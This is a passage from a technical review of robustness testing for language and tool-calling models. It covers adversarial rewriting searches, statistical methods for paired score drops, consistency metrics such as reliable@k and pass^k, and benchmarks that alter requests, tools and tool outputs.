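The search lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. Kumaran and colleagues report that accuracy fell for 52.4 percent of cases, compared with 12.7 percent for one-pass rewriting and 13.3 percent with web access. One-pass rewriting barely changed average accuracy on FinQA and ContractNLI, and raised it by about 4 points on PubMedQA. Larger models were not clearly more resistant to the search. Average drops were 21.5, 25.2 and 21.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

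The one-pass rewrites mostly lengthened or paraphrased the text. One replaced "15 degrees head-down tilt" with a fuller description of the same position, which may even have helped the model being tested. Web access made the rewrites more authentic, but the deciding number or clause was still easy to find. The rewriting model also received no feedback on which versions the tested model got wrong.

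The comparison does not show how much the evolutionary part of the search contributes, because HARDEN had up to 44 attempts at each item and the baselines had one. A baseline that wrote 44 independent versions and kept the one with the lowest score would have shown whether building on earlier variants helps beyond simply making more attempts. The search also takes a lot of compute, since a single item may need 440 responses from the model under test, in addition to the calls for writing and checking.

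None of the three benchmarks involves tool calls. Their inputs are long documents, which give a search plenty of room to add similar rows or legal boilerplate, whereas a request to book a restaurant is often one sentence. Models with reasoning enabled might also show a smaller drop, but Kumaran and colleagues did not test them on the altered items. The method could work on requests that include long pasted emails or conversations, though the size of the drop would probably differ.

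A search can also train the rewriter itself, as *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for tool calls.

### When people and automatic checks disagree

Claude wrote and checked HARDEN's variants, so it could misread something when writing a variant and repeat the mistake when checking it. To test the checks, Kumaran and colleagues recruited people who worked in finance or health care and used the majority view of three people on each case.

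To judge correctness, participants compared 40 original items with their rewrites, with the changes highlighted. The automatic check had accepted 20 of the rewrites and rejected 20. Participants accepted 39, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

Either the check was too strict or the participants missed real errors. A second test suggests that the check was at least not rejecting rewrites at random. The researchers labelled 25 finance pairs themselves and agreed on 21, and the check matched 18 of those labels. The check caught all ten rewrites in which a model had deliberately broken the answer, but it accepted two other invalid rewrites, one with a mismatched location and one with a shifted time period. In a restaurant request, similar mistakes could mean the wrong branch of Luigi's or the wrong day.

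Participants and the realism check agreed on only 51.7 percent of finance cases. The check accepted 90 percent of the genuine benchmark cases and none of those written by GPT-3.5, an old and weak model. Participants accepted only 60 percent of the genuine cases, the same share as for GPT-3.5's, so their verdict is a poor standard for judging the check. Agreement on the medical cases was higher, at 85 percent, but mainly because both accepted most cases. The check accepted 90 percent of GPT-3.5's medical cases, and participants accepted 60 percent.

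Human audits can also miss errors, so reviewers of tool-call variants should write the call themselves before they see the expected one. Entering a party size for "two friends and I" forces a reviewer to count the people. A reviewer who only compares two similar requests may notice just that both contain "two".

Reviewers should audit a sample of the variants that the benchmark will use, and a smaller sample of rejected ones to find out whether the checks are too strict. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours of expert time for their 496 tasks, or about 11 minutes each, so auditing 100 variants at that rate would take about 18 hours. If the reviewers found no faults in those 100, up to 3 percent of the whole set could still be faulty.

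### How searching for failures distorts the score

The variants that a search selects are not typical of what users write. If the search tries 44 versions of a request and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score estimates how badly a model can do on a plausible wording. This near-worst-case figure is useful to a developer looking for bugs, but a restaurant can't use it to estimate how often ordinary bookings will go wrong.

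#### Low scores by chance

Suppose a model gets an item right 80 percent of the time and none of the 44 rewrites makes it harder. With ten responses to each, a typical rewrite will score 8 out of 10, but the lowest of the 44 will average about 5. Reporting that lowest score would show a drop of about 30 points due only to chance. If the checks left only 20 rewrites, the lowest would still average about 5.5.

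Chance matters much less where the model is nearly always right, and it is a poor explanation for the confidentiality agreement's fall from ten correct answers to three. But Kumaran and colleagues don't describe retesting the variants they selected, so the overall drops are probably somewhat too large. Collecting new responses to each selected variant and reporting only those would remove this bias.

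#### Faulty items among the failures

A search for failures also finds broken items. Say that 5 percent of the variants that pass the checks have a wrong expected call, and that a model fails all of them. If the model also fails 20 percent of the sound variants, faulty items make up about 21 percent of its failures:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

For a better model, which fails only 5 percent of the sound variants, the share is 51 percent. Even with checks that were adequate for a weak model, mistakes in the benchmark may cause most of a strong model's failures.

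HARDEN's rule that the score must be above zero filters out some faulty requests. A model that always books for three would score zero on the faulty request about two friends, so the search would discard that request. But if the model miscounted once in ten responses, its score would be 0.1, and the search would treat the request as an excellent hard variant. The rule is even weaker for questions with three possible answers, because a model that guesses has a 98 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

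Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found signs of the same problem in practice in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four language-understanding datasets with 18 different models in turn, each time removing the items that were easy for that model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model.

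In the two datasets with individual human labels, stronger filters also left more items that people had disagreed on. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Such items can still be useful, but it is hard to defend a single correct answer for them.

#### Unfairness to the model used in the search

The filtering also changed how the models ranked. Almost every model ranked lower when it had served as the filter, usually by several places. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring the items' difficulty with the model that selected them.

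HARDEN ran a separate search against each Qwen model, so its results cannot be used to rank the three. The 35B model scored 50.4 percent on the altered PubMedQA items and the 397B model scored 37.9 percent, but they answered different variants. To compare the models, researchers would have to give them the same variants, preferably ones selected using a different model.

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses several models at once to select variants. For each item, it picks three models from a pool of six and favours the rewrite on which the three do worst on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 87.8 to 52.1 percent, while selecting with only one model lowered it to 63.7 percent.

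Using three models made the items harder, but there is less evidence that it made them fairer. Liu and colleagues measured how evenly failures were spread across the pool. Compared with selection by one model, selection by three spread failures slightly more evenly on two benchmarks and slightly less evenly on GSM8K. The six models that guided the selection were also the ones tested, so the results do not show how an outside model would fare.

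Three mathematics experts reviewed 100 of the new GSM8K problems and found 96 valid and correctly answered. That error rate is too low to explain drops of 13 to 48 points. In one published failure, the rewrite left out a time limit needed to solve the problem, and the checking model did not detect the omission.

### Two tests for an added constraint

Adding one constraint at a time and testing it is simpler than a search. Ye and colleagues built their constraints around a known solution, but Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, start from existing science problems with reference answers. They add requirements such as a number of decimal places or an answer in capital letters, and a language model applies two tests:

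- The new request states the constraint clearly.
- The original reference answer is still sufficient, apart from its formatting.

If either test fails, the system tries up to three times, then chooses another constraint from the same category. If no constraint in the category works, it skips the category. The choice doesn't depend on any model's failures, so the procedure avoids the selection effects of a search.

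Even with the tests, the items needed human review. Two annotators checked every item for clarity and contradictions, and the team revised 884 (35 percent) of the 2,527 items in the final benchmark. The paper does not break the revisions down by reason, so some may have been only for style.

For tool calls, the second test needs adjusting. SciMIF's rule would reject a request for an outdoor table, because that request is meant to make the original call insufficient. A suitable test would require the updated call to satisfy the new request and the original call to fail it. If the original call still satisfies the request, the author can keep the item as an answer-preserving variant but should not count it as a test of whether the model obeyed a new constraint.

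## Measuring the loss and finding its cause

Once the variants have passed their checks, the model answers the original and the variant of every request, and the researcher compares the scores. A lower score on the variants may mean that the change confused the model, but it may also come from chance, faulty variants, a strict grader or the loss of familiar wording.

### Absolute and relative drop

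Suppose a model answers 199 requests and one reworded version of each. It gets 189 of the originals right (95.0 percent) and 181 of the variants (91.0 percent). If *A*₀ is its accuracy on the originals and *A*₁ its accuracy on the variants, then

absolute drop = *A*₀ − *A*₁ = 4.0 percentage points

relative drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀ = 4.2 percent

The absolute drop is the same as the paired drop. The absolute and relative drops are close here because the model started near 100 percent. For a model that falls from 40 to 36 percent, the absolute drop is again 4 points but the relative drop is 10 percent, so readers need the starting score to interpret "a 10 percent drop."

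Both figures can make a loss look small when accuracy is high. The model in the example made 10 mistakes on the originals and 18 on the variants, an increase of 80 percent. Someone who has to fix wrong bookings would notice that increase more than the 4-point drop.

### Whether the drop could be chance

The two accuracies do not show which items changed:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
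| **Original right** | 175 | 14 |
| **Original wrong** | 6 | 4 |

Rewording turned 14 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 8. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item whenever two sets of scores cover the same questions. Here an item counts as 1 if only the original was right, −1 if only the variant was right, and 0 if nothing changed. The 199 differences have an average of 0.040 and a variance of 0.0994, which gives

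standard error = √(0.0994 / 199) ≈ 0.022

95% margin = 1.96 × standard error ≈ 0.044

The drop is therefore 4.0 points, give or take 4.4, so the range just includes zero. Treating the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of requests would widen the margin to 5.0 points. Pairing the two versions of each request narrows it because a request that is easy in one version is usually easy in the other.

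The exact McNemar test can also be applied to the same data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the test ignores items with the same result both times because they favour neither side. If rewording made no difference overall, each of the 20 items that changed would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 6 would then occur about 12 percent of the time, so *p* ≈ 0.12. The result suggests a real drop but is too weak to establish one.

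With twice as many items and the same pattern, the split would be 28 to 12 and *p* about 0.02. If only 8 items had changed, all from right to wrong, the two accuracies would have been the same as in the example, but *p* would have been 0.008. A study should therefore publish the number of items that changed in each direction as well as the drop in accuracy.

The calculation changes if each request has several variants. Three rewordings of 199 requests make 597 variants, but a model that misunderstands one rewording of a request is likely to misunderstand the others. Miller advises treating such related questions as a cluster. In one example, MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, this correction made the standard error 1.9 times as large. If every request has the same number of variants, a simple method is to average the differences for each original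 request and then apply the formula to the 199 averages.

Testing many models also produces false alarms. If rewording affects none of nine models, the chance that at least one still shows a drop or gain with *p* < 0.05 can reach 37 percent when the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is a simple but strict correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both the pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

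### Running the original requests again

The McNemar test checks whether results changed more often in one direction than the other. It doesn't measure how many of the 20 changes were caused by the rewording, because a model may answer the same request differently on another run. To estimate that number, the researcher has to run the original requests again. If the second run changes 18 results, nine in each direction, the 20 changes after rewording are close to the model's normal variation. If it changes only two, rewording probably caused most of the 20, including some of the improvements.

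A second run of the original requests is especially important when a study keeps only the items that the model got right the first time. Suppose the model has an 80 percent chance of getting each item right. The selected originals score 100 percent on the first run, but they will score about 80 percent on the next. Comparing the variants with the first run would show a drop of about 20 points even if the variants were no harder. Using the second run as the baseline avoids this.

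Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of variation on 150 BFCL items. They ran each original request ten times and four slightly altered versions of it five times each. The alterations removed extra spaces, put labels around the request, or added a general instruction to use the tools or to answer with a tool call. None changed the values the call needed.

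Each model's accuracy differed by no more than about 2 points across the four versions, but the set of items it got right varied more. The table shows the share of items on which two runs typically disagreed, calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

| Model | Two runs of the same request | Two altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
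| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Altering the prompt made no more difference for Llama 3.3 70B than rerunning the same prompt, but it did affect the other two models on a few items. The paper reports that altered prompts caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeated runs, but this ratio compares the spread across single items with the spread across whole scores, which is naturally much smaller. When both are measured per item, the ratio of standard deviations is between about 1 and 4.5.

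Chen, Qian and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. If a model gets a one-word answer right 55 percent of the time with the original wording and 45 percent with the new one, many runs at the normal temperature will show a drop of 10 points on that item. At temperature 0, the model is always right on the original and always wrong on the variant, so the same slight change in its preference shows up as a drop of 100 points.

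It is better to keep the temperature that the finished product will use and average several runs. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions vary widely in difficulty, running each question twice instead of once lowers the variance of the overall score by a third, and running each four times lowers it by half. More runs can't lower the variance by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest depends on which questions the benchmark contains.

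When a language model grades the tool calls, its verdicts may also vary. Grading the same saved calls several times would show how much of the variation comes from the grader.

### How errors in the test look like fragility

Repeated runs will not reveal a mistake in the benchmark, because it produces the same wrong verdict each time. Suppose a model would get 95 percent of the variants right, exactly as it did with the originals, but 10 percent of the variants have a wrong expected call or a grader that rejects the right one. If the model fails all of those, its measured accuracy is

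0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

The study reports a drop of 9.5 points for a model whose behaviour has not changed. Only errors that the alteration introduces have this effect. If the original version had the same wrong expected call, the model would fail both versions, which would lower both scores without adding to the drop.

The "Miami, FL" failures were of this sort, and other kinds of test have similar problems. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs and, in some versions, to put the code inside JSON. The line breaks in that code were sometimes formatted in a way that stopped it from running. The researchers corrected this before grading. Without the correction, pass rates would have fallen almost to zero, and the models would have seemed unable to program when asked for JSON.

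Grading errors can also change which model appears to be best. *Flaw or Artifact?* ranked four open models on science questions under 12 versions of the prompt. The rankings under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 when a language model graded the answers.

Some grading errors hide a loss instead. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a customer-service task in which the user asks to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything, and it passed because the task's expected result was an unchanged database. On a task like this, an alteration that made a model give up could raise its score.

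A researcher can estimate how much of a drop comes from faulty variants by having people audit a sample of them. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on the originals and 82 percent on the variants, and 10 of 100 audited variants are faulty. Dividing 0.82 by 0.90 gives an accuracy of about 91 percent on the sound variants, so the real drop would be about 4 points instead of 13. But with a sample of only 100, the true share of faulty variants could be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent, which puts accuracy on the sound ones between about 86 and almost 100 percent.

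In a small study, reviewing every failure is more accurate. The example with 199 items has 28 failures across both versions, so a person could check them all in a few hours. The reviewer should not know which calls came from variants, since someone who expects rewording to cause grading errors may judge those calls more leniently. The reviewer also needs to check a sample of the passes, or they will find only the grading errors that made the model look worse.

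### Passing every version and passing every run

A model's average score can stay steady across wordings even when the model fails different items under each one. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, people graded answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 versions of the prompt. The verdict was the same for all 12 versions on 73 percent of the questions and varied on the rest.

Reliable@k measures this consistency directly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced it for groups of related prompts. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model passes version *j* of item *i*, and 0 if it fails. For *N* items with *k* versions each,

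reliable@k = (1/*N*) × the sum over all items of (*r*ᵢ₁ × *r*ᵢ₂ × … × *r*ᵢₖ)

One failure makes the whole product zero.

Pass^k asks the same of repeated runs. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the TauBench customer-service tasks, and is the chance that a model succeeds in all *k* runs of the same task. If the model succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

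pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A model that passes nine runs out of ten has a pass^1 of 0.9 on that task but a pass^5 of 126/252, or 0.5, since half of all possible sets of five runs include the failure. (The similarly named pass@k is much easier, because it needs only one success in *k* runs.)

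Both measures fall quickly as *k* grows. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of passing each of ten versions passes all ten only 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.737). The same would be true if all ten versions were worded identically, so a low reliable@10 does not by itself show that wording matters.

Comparing reliable@10 with pass^10 helps separate failures caused by differences between versions of a request from those that occur even when the same request is repeated. If changing the wording has no effect, running ten versions is like running the original ten times, and the two measures should agree at the same temperature. If both were 74 percent, the model would be a little unreliable whatever the wording. If reliable@10 were 74 percent but pass^10 were 95 percent, most of the failures would come from differences between the versions. Some versions might still be faulty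 or harder, which pass^10 cannot show.

### IFEval++

In December 2025, Dong and colleagues applied reliable@k to close counterparts of all three changes to a request. Their benchmark, IFEval++, tests whether a model follows instructions about its written reply, but does not test tool calls. It extends IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a reply entirely in capital letters.

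Each of the 541 items has ten versions: the original and three of each kind of alteration. One original is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject, still at least 400 words long |
| Distractor instruction | Also asks for plain text, with a blank line between paragraphs |
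| Altered constraint | Asks for around 450 words |

When a prompt had no constraint with an adjustable value, the researchers changed the task and kept the requirement. Unlike a remark about someone's sister, the distractor is an instruction that the user wants the model to follow. The grader checks only the original requirements.

#### The word-limit pilot

Dong and colleagues began with 48 prompts that set a word limit. They varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten and phrased each one with "at least", "at most" and "around", which made 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell between neighbouring limits. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail, even though the new limit is slightly looser. "Around" was the hardest wording, and the larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

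#### Checking the variants

A language model wrote the altered prompts, and GPT-5-mini checked them. The checker saw the grading program's code, so it could judge whether a prompt asked for what the program tested. It caught 898 of 900 prompts with planted errors. The researchers had used those prompts to improve the checker's instructions, which would inflate the result, but it then caught 2,997 of another 3,000.

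Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by accident, and the paper gives no error rate for the finished variants. Even a small error rate matters because one faulty variant makes the whole group count as a failure. Each item has nine altered variants, so if 1 percent of variants were faulty, with the faults spread at random, about 8.6 percent of items would have at least one faulty variant. If 10 percent were faulty, 61 percent of items would.

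Some of the original prompts were also faulty, and Dong and colleagues list about 50 that they revised. One required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the grader accepted only replies with fewer than six.

#### Results for 46 models

The researchers tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. These are the scores for four of them, in percent. Each middle column shows reliable@4, the share of items on which the model passed the original and all three versions of that kind.

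| Model | Original | Rewording | Distractor | Altered constraint or task | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop in performance of the 46 models, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the largest. Rewording reduced most models' performance the least. Distractors and altered constraints usually reduced it more, probably because they change what the model has to write. When a test adds an instruction, the model has to follow it in the same reply, so some of the loss may come from the added work rather than from distraction.

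The relative drop exaggerates the difference between strong and weak models, since a model that fails often has little chance of passing all ten prompts. A drop alone is also not evidence of sensitivity. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently at its original rate of 95.9 percent, it would have passed all ten on only 66 percent of items. Its actual rate of 78.4 percent is higher because its failures are concentrated in certain items.

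For four models, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times, which makes the comparison with pass^10 possible:

| Model | Original | pass^10 | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

All four models passed ten different versions less often than ten runs of one prompt, by 12 to 18 points. The true gap is probably larger, because the repeated runs used temperature 1, which adds random variation, while the ten versions used temperature 0. This is good evidence that the alterations matter, though some of the gap may come from faulty or harder versions.

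Models can rank differently on consistency and accuracy. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10. The size of the drop also varied widely with the type of requirement. Averaged over six models, it was 3.1 points when the reply needed a title in a set format, 35.7 points when it had to be in JSON, and 41.0 points when it had to be in capitals. JSON is also a common format for tool calls, but the JSON figure comes from a small group of prompts, and a model's built-in tool-calling format may be more reliable than JSON written on request.

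### When unfamiliar wording looks like added difficulty

Even when a variant is sound and its score is well measured, the reason for the drop can remain unclear. Published test questions often use standard wording that models have seen many times in training. Rewording removes that familiar wording, so a question can seem harder even though its answer and method are unchanged.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) suggests how large the effect can be in programming problems. The study used 12 pairs of problems, and the two problems in each pair differ slightly in structure. One is in the class P, which means that some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. The other is NP-complete, and nobody has found such an algorithm for it. One example is colouring the points of a network so that no two connected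 points match. Checking whether two colours are enough is in P, but checking whether three are enough is NP-complete.

Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly rewrote the textbook statements as practical scenarios, stopping after ten rounds or once four other models had failed. Programs confirmed that a reference solution still gave the right output for every example. Three students who took part in programming contests reviewed 480 of the rewritten statements and found 20 (4.2 percent) that changed the task or introduced an error. Mistakes at that rate would lower scores by a few points at most.

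Twelve models then wrote programs for the original and the final versions:

| Class | Original wording | Rewritten | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points | 34% |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points | 32% |

The gap between the classes narrowed from 24.6 to 14.5 points. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that familiar textbook wording caused part of the original gap by helping models more on the P problems. Consistent with this, models solved the P version of a problem about finding groups in a network 99 percent of the time in its usual wording, but their success rate fell by 52.3 points without it.

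The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both classes lost a similar share of their correct answers, about a third. The P problems lost more points partly because their scores started higher. Some of the rewriting also made the text harder to read by stating limits indirectly, putting the goal after the constraints, or making an easy problem look as if it needed an advanced method. Like HARDEN's search, the process also selected for failure, so the results are not typical of ordinary rewording.

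A set of newly written requests would help show whether a tool-calling model does worse on reworded requests because it has lost familiar text or because of the new wording itself. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on public benchmark requests and 88 percent on reworded versions. The researcher writes new requests for the same tools, in equally plain language, and rewords those too. If the model scores 89 percent on the new plain requests and 88 percent on their rewordings, most of the 7-point drop came from losing familiar text. If it scores 95 and 88 percent, familiarity with the public requests is a poor explanation, and the new wording probably caused the drop. People or several other models would need to check that the new requests are as difficult as the old ones.

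### Testing changes alone and together

Real requests may contain a constraint, unusual wording and an irrelevant remark at once. Adding up the drops in score from three separate tests will predict the combined drop only if the changes don't affect one another. A factorial design tests every combination, so three changes, each absent or present, require eight versions of every original request.

Here is how the results might look for 199 booking requests, with invented accuracies:

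| Changes | Accuracy | Prediction from single changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | |
| Constraint | 90% | |
| Rewording | 93% | |
| Distractor | 92% | |
| Constraint and rewording | 88% | 88% |
| Constraint and distractor | 80% | 87% |
| Rewording and distractor | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 78% | 85% |

The constraint alone lowers the score by 5 points and the distractor alone by 3, so the model should score 87 percent with both if their effects simply add up. It scores 80 percent, and the 7-point difference is the interaction between them. This could happen if the constraint says that the couple must leave by 8.45 pm and the distractor mentions that the user's sister left at 9.30. The model might ignore the sister's time when it only has to copy "7 pm", but confuse the two times when it has to work out when to start.

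With all three changes, the score is also 7 points lower than predicted. The shortfall is the same for the constraint and distractor without rewording, so the three together produce no further interaction. Testing only the original and the fully altered request would have shown a 17-point drop but not its main cause.

Jadhav and colleagues used a larger design of this kind for code generation. They varied the output format, the role given to the model ("persona") and the urgency of the request, with three levels of each, which made 27 versions of 164 programming problems. Five OpenAI models answered each version once. For every combination of all three changes, the researchers calculated

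interaction = actual accuracy − (baseline + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, when GPT-4o mini had to reply in JSON, as an expert programmer, to a moderately urgent request. Some changes that were harmless or helpful alone lowered accuracy when combined. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did not show this weakness. Requiring a format improved the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model.

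Jadhav and colleagues call their measure a three-way interaction, but it also includes any interaction between two of the changes. In the booking example, it would be −7 points, all from the interaction between one pair of changes. The 12.2 points are also the largest of 40 such figures, so they may be partly due to chance. However, the GPT-4o models consistently showed shortfalls of 3 to 12 points.

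The four versions with the constraint share an updated expected tool call, and the other four keep the original. Adding a version with a neutral sentence, like the clauses Qu and Gomes used, would show how much of the distractor's effect comes from length alone.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a single drop because it combines four accuracies instead of two. If the margin on one drop is 4.4 points with 199 items, the margin on an interaction between two changes will be about 6.2 points, assuming independent errors. The 7-point interaction in the example would barely exceed that margin, and detecting a 3-point interaction would take roughly 850 items.

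## How altered requests compare with altered tools and tool outputs

A tool-calling model reads the user's request, the tools' schemas and the output of each call. Added constraints, rewording and irrelevant details change only the request, so a model could pass every such test and still fail when, for example, a booking system times out.

Two benchmarks from 2026 changed the requests, the tools and the tool outputs for the same tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much each kind of change matters. The newest models they tested date from early 2026, so the failures below may not apply to the models of late 2026.

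### Twenty-two changes to 199 tasks

Zhou and colleagues published AgentRobustBench in May 2026 and have since revised it. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five benchmarks, including 32 from BFCL and 74 from API-Bank, whose items often contain a dialogue leading up to the request. They applied each of 22 changes to every task that allowed it, which produced 3,522 variants. A program graded every answer.

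Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, including two they had trained on altered tasks of this kind. One of the 21 is OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, and the other 20 are open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the open models build on models from September 2024 (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2) or April 2025 (Qwen3), and the newest is Qwen3.5-9B, from early 2026. The models scored between 52 and 78 percent on the unaltered tasks.

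The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a minus sign means a gain. The averages combine the paper's results for individual models.

| Change | Average of 21 models | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in the request | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Reworded request | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Reworded argument descriptions | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Extra tools related to the right one | 8.5 | 12.1 |
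| Second tool with the same name (five versions) | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Two similar tools that differ in cost or speed (four versions) | 30.7 | 13.3 |
| New correct tool with an abbreviated name (two versions) | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| First call returns unreadable data | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| First call times out | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| First call returns a server error | 23.3 | 9.5 |
| First call's output breaks the tool's schema | 30.5 | 18.6 |
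| Too many calls in the past minute | 43.4 | 63.8 |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49.0 | 61.3 |

Zhou and colleagues summarize the losses as under 5 points from changes to wording and spelling, roughly 40 from misleading information about tools, and roughly 30 from errors while a tool runs. On those figures, a test that alters only the request would miss most of what goes wrong. But both of the larger figures include cases where the model may have acted sensibly.

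### What inflates the largest drops

In one task, a user asks for the capital of Brazil and the toolset includes a tool named `country_info.capital`. The altered version keeps the question and the old tool but adds another tool, `cou_info.cap`, and the benchmark counts only the new tool as correct. A model that called the old tool, with Brazil as the country, got no credit.

Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias towards familiar names. But a tool whose name matches the question is a reasonable choice when the user hasn't asked for a different one. All 21 models, including those that did well on everything else, scored between 4 and 22 percent on the two changes of this type, which suggests a problem with the expected call.

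The four changes involving cost and speed are fairer, but they aren't purely changes to the tools. In a calendar task, the user also asks for "a cost-effective option", and the toolset offers two versions of the tool with different stated costs. This adds a constraint to the request, though on which tool to use rather than on an argument. Models lost about 26 points on average when the wrong version had a neutral name, and about 36 when its name ended in a word such as "Budget" or "Fast" that contradicted its description. The misleading name therefore accounts for about 10 points of the loss, and having to compare two tools accounts for the rest.

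These losses are also inexact because they compare scores on different sets of tasks. Zhou and colleagues could make the six changes to only some of the 199 tasks (696 variants, or 116 per change on average), yet they subtract the resulting scores from accuracy on all 199. If the tasks they left out were easier than the rest, the reported drop is too large. The largest MUA-RL model, with 32 billion parameters, even scored up to 6 points higher when the toolset contained two tools with the same name. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the duplicate helped the model tell the tools apart, but the tasks used for this change may instead have been easier than the full set.

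#### When trying again is the wrong response

For the runtime errors, the benchmark intercepts the model's first call and returns an error message. The model passes if it then makes the correct call, which is reasonable to expect after a timeout. In one case, a user asked for an account balance and supplied the access code. The model made the right call, received a timeout message, and asked for the code again instead of retrying.

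When credentials are rejected with a message that they are invalid or expired, sending them again should fail, so a careful assistant would tell the user. Waiting is the normal response to a limit on calls per minute. o4-mini lost over 60 points on each of these two errors but less than 10 after a timeout or server error, much as one would expect of a model that retries only when a retry might work. Excluding the two errors reduces the average loss from 29 to about 21 points and o4-mini's from 28 to about 10.

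Some of the remaining failures are serious. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout on up to three calls in a row, the share of tasks in which a 3-billion-parameter model recovered fell from 47.7 to 14.6 percent. Altering the request would not have revealed this weakness.

### Typing errors cost more than rewording

The "under 5 points" figure for wording and spelling is an average over four changes. Two of them affect only the tools' documentation and made almost no difference. Typing errors in the request lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points.

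GPT-4o mini wrote the errors because stronger models tended to correct them instead. Its instructions ruled out errors in names, numbers and technical terms, but it sometimes made them anyway. In one hospital appointment, the patient became "Jonh" and the doctor "Dr. Smmith". A model that copies those names will fail if the grader expects the original spelling, and one that corrects them is guessing. Part of the 7.7 points may come from variants like this, but GPT-5.4 audited 50 pairs and found only one such case, and no request whose purpose had changed.

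Rewording alone cost 2.1 points on average. Results ranged from a gain of 1 point to o4-mini's loss of 8.5, and 18 of the 21 models lost accuracy. The paper gives a margin of 8 to 10 points on each of these drops, so none is distinguishable from zero by its own calculation. (For the average of the four text changes, the margins are about 7 points.)

Those margins are wider than necessary. They match what one would get by treating the two sets of scores as independent, although both cover the same 199 tasks. o4-mini lost a net 17 tasks, which would be significant in a paired test unless about 75 or more of its results changed, counting both gains and losses. Its drop is therefore probably real. The average drop is harder to interpret because 2.1 points is only about four tasks and every model answered the same rewordings, so four faulty rewordings that made every model fail could account for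 it.

### Why studies disagree about rewording

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also used about 200 tasks, but they found that rewording did much more harm than extra tools. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite:

| Study | Average drop, reworded request | Average drop, extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | 14 points | 4 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 points | 8.5 points |

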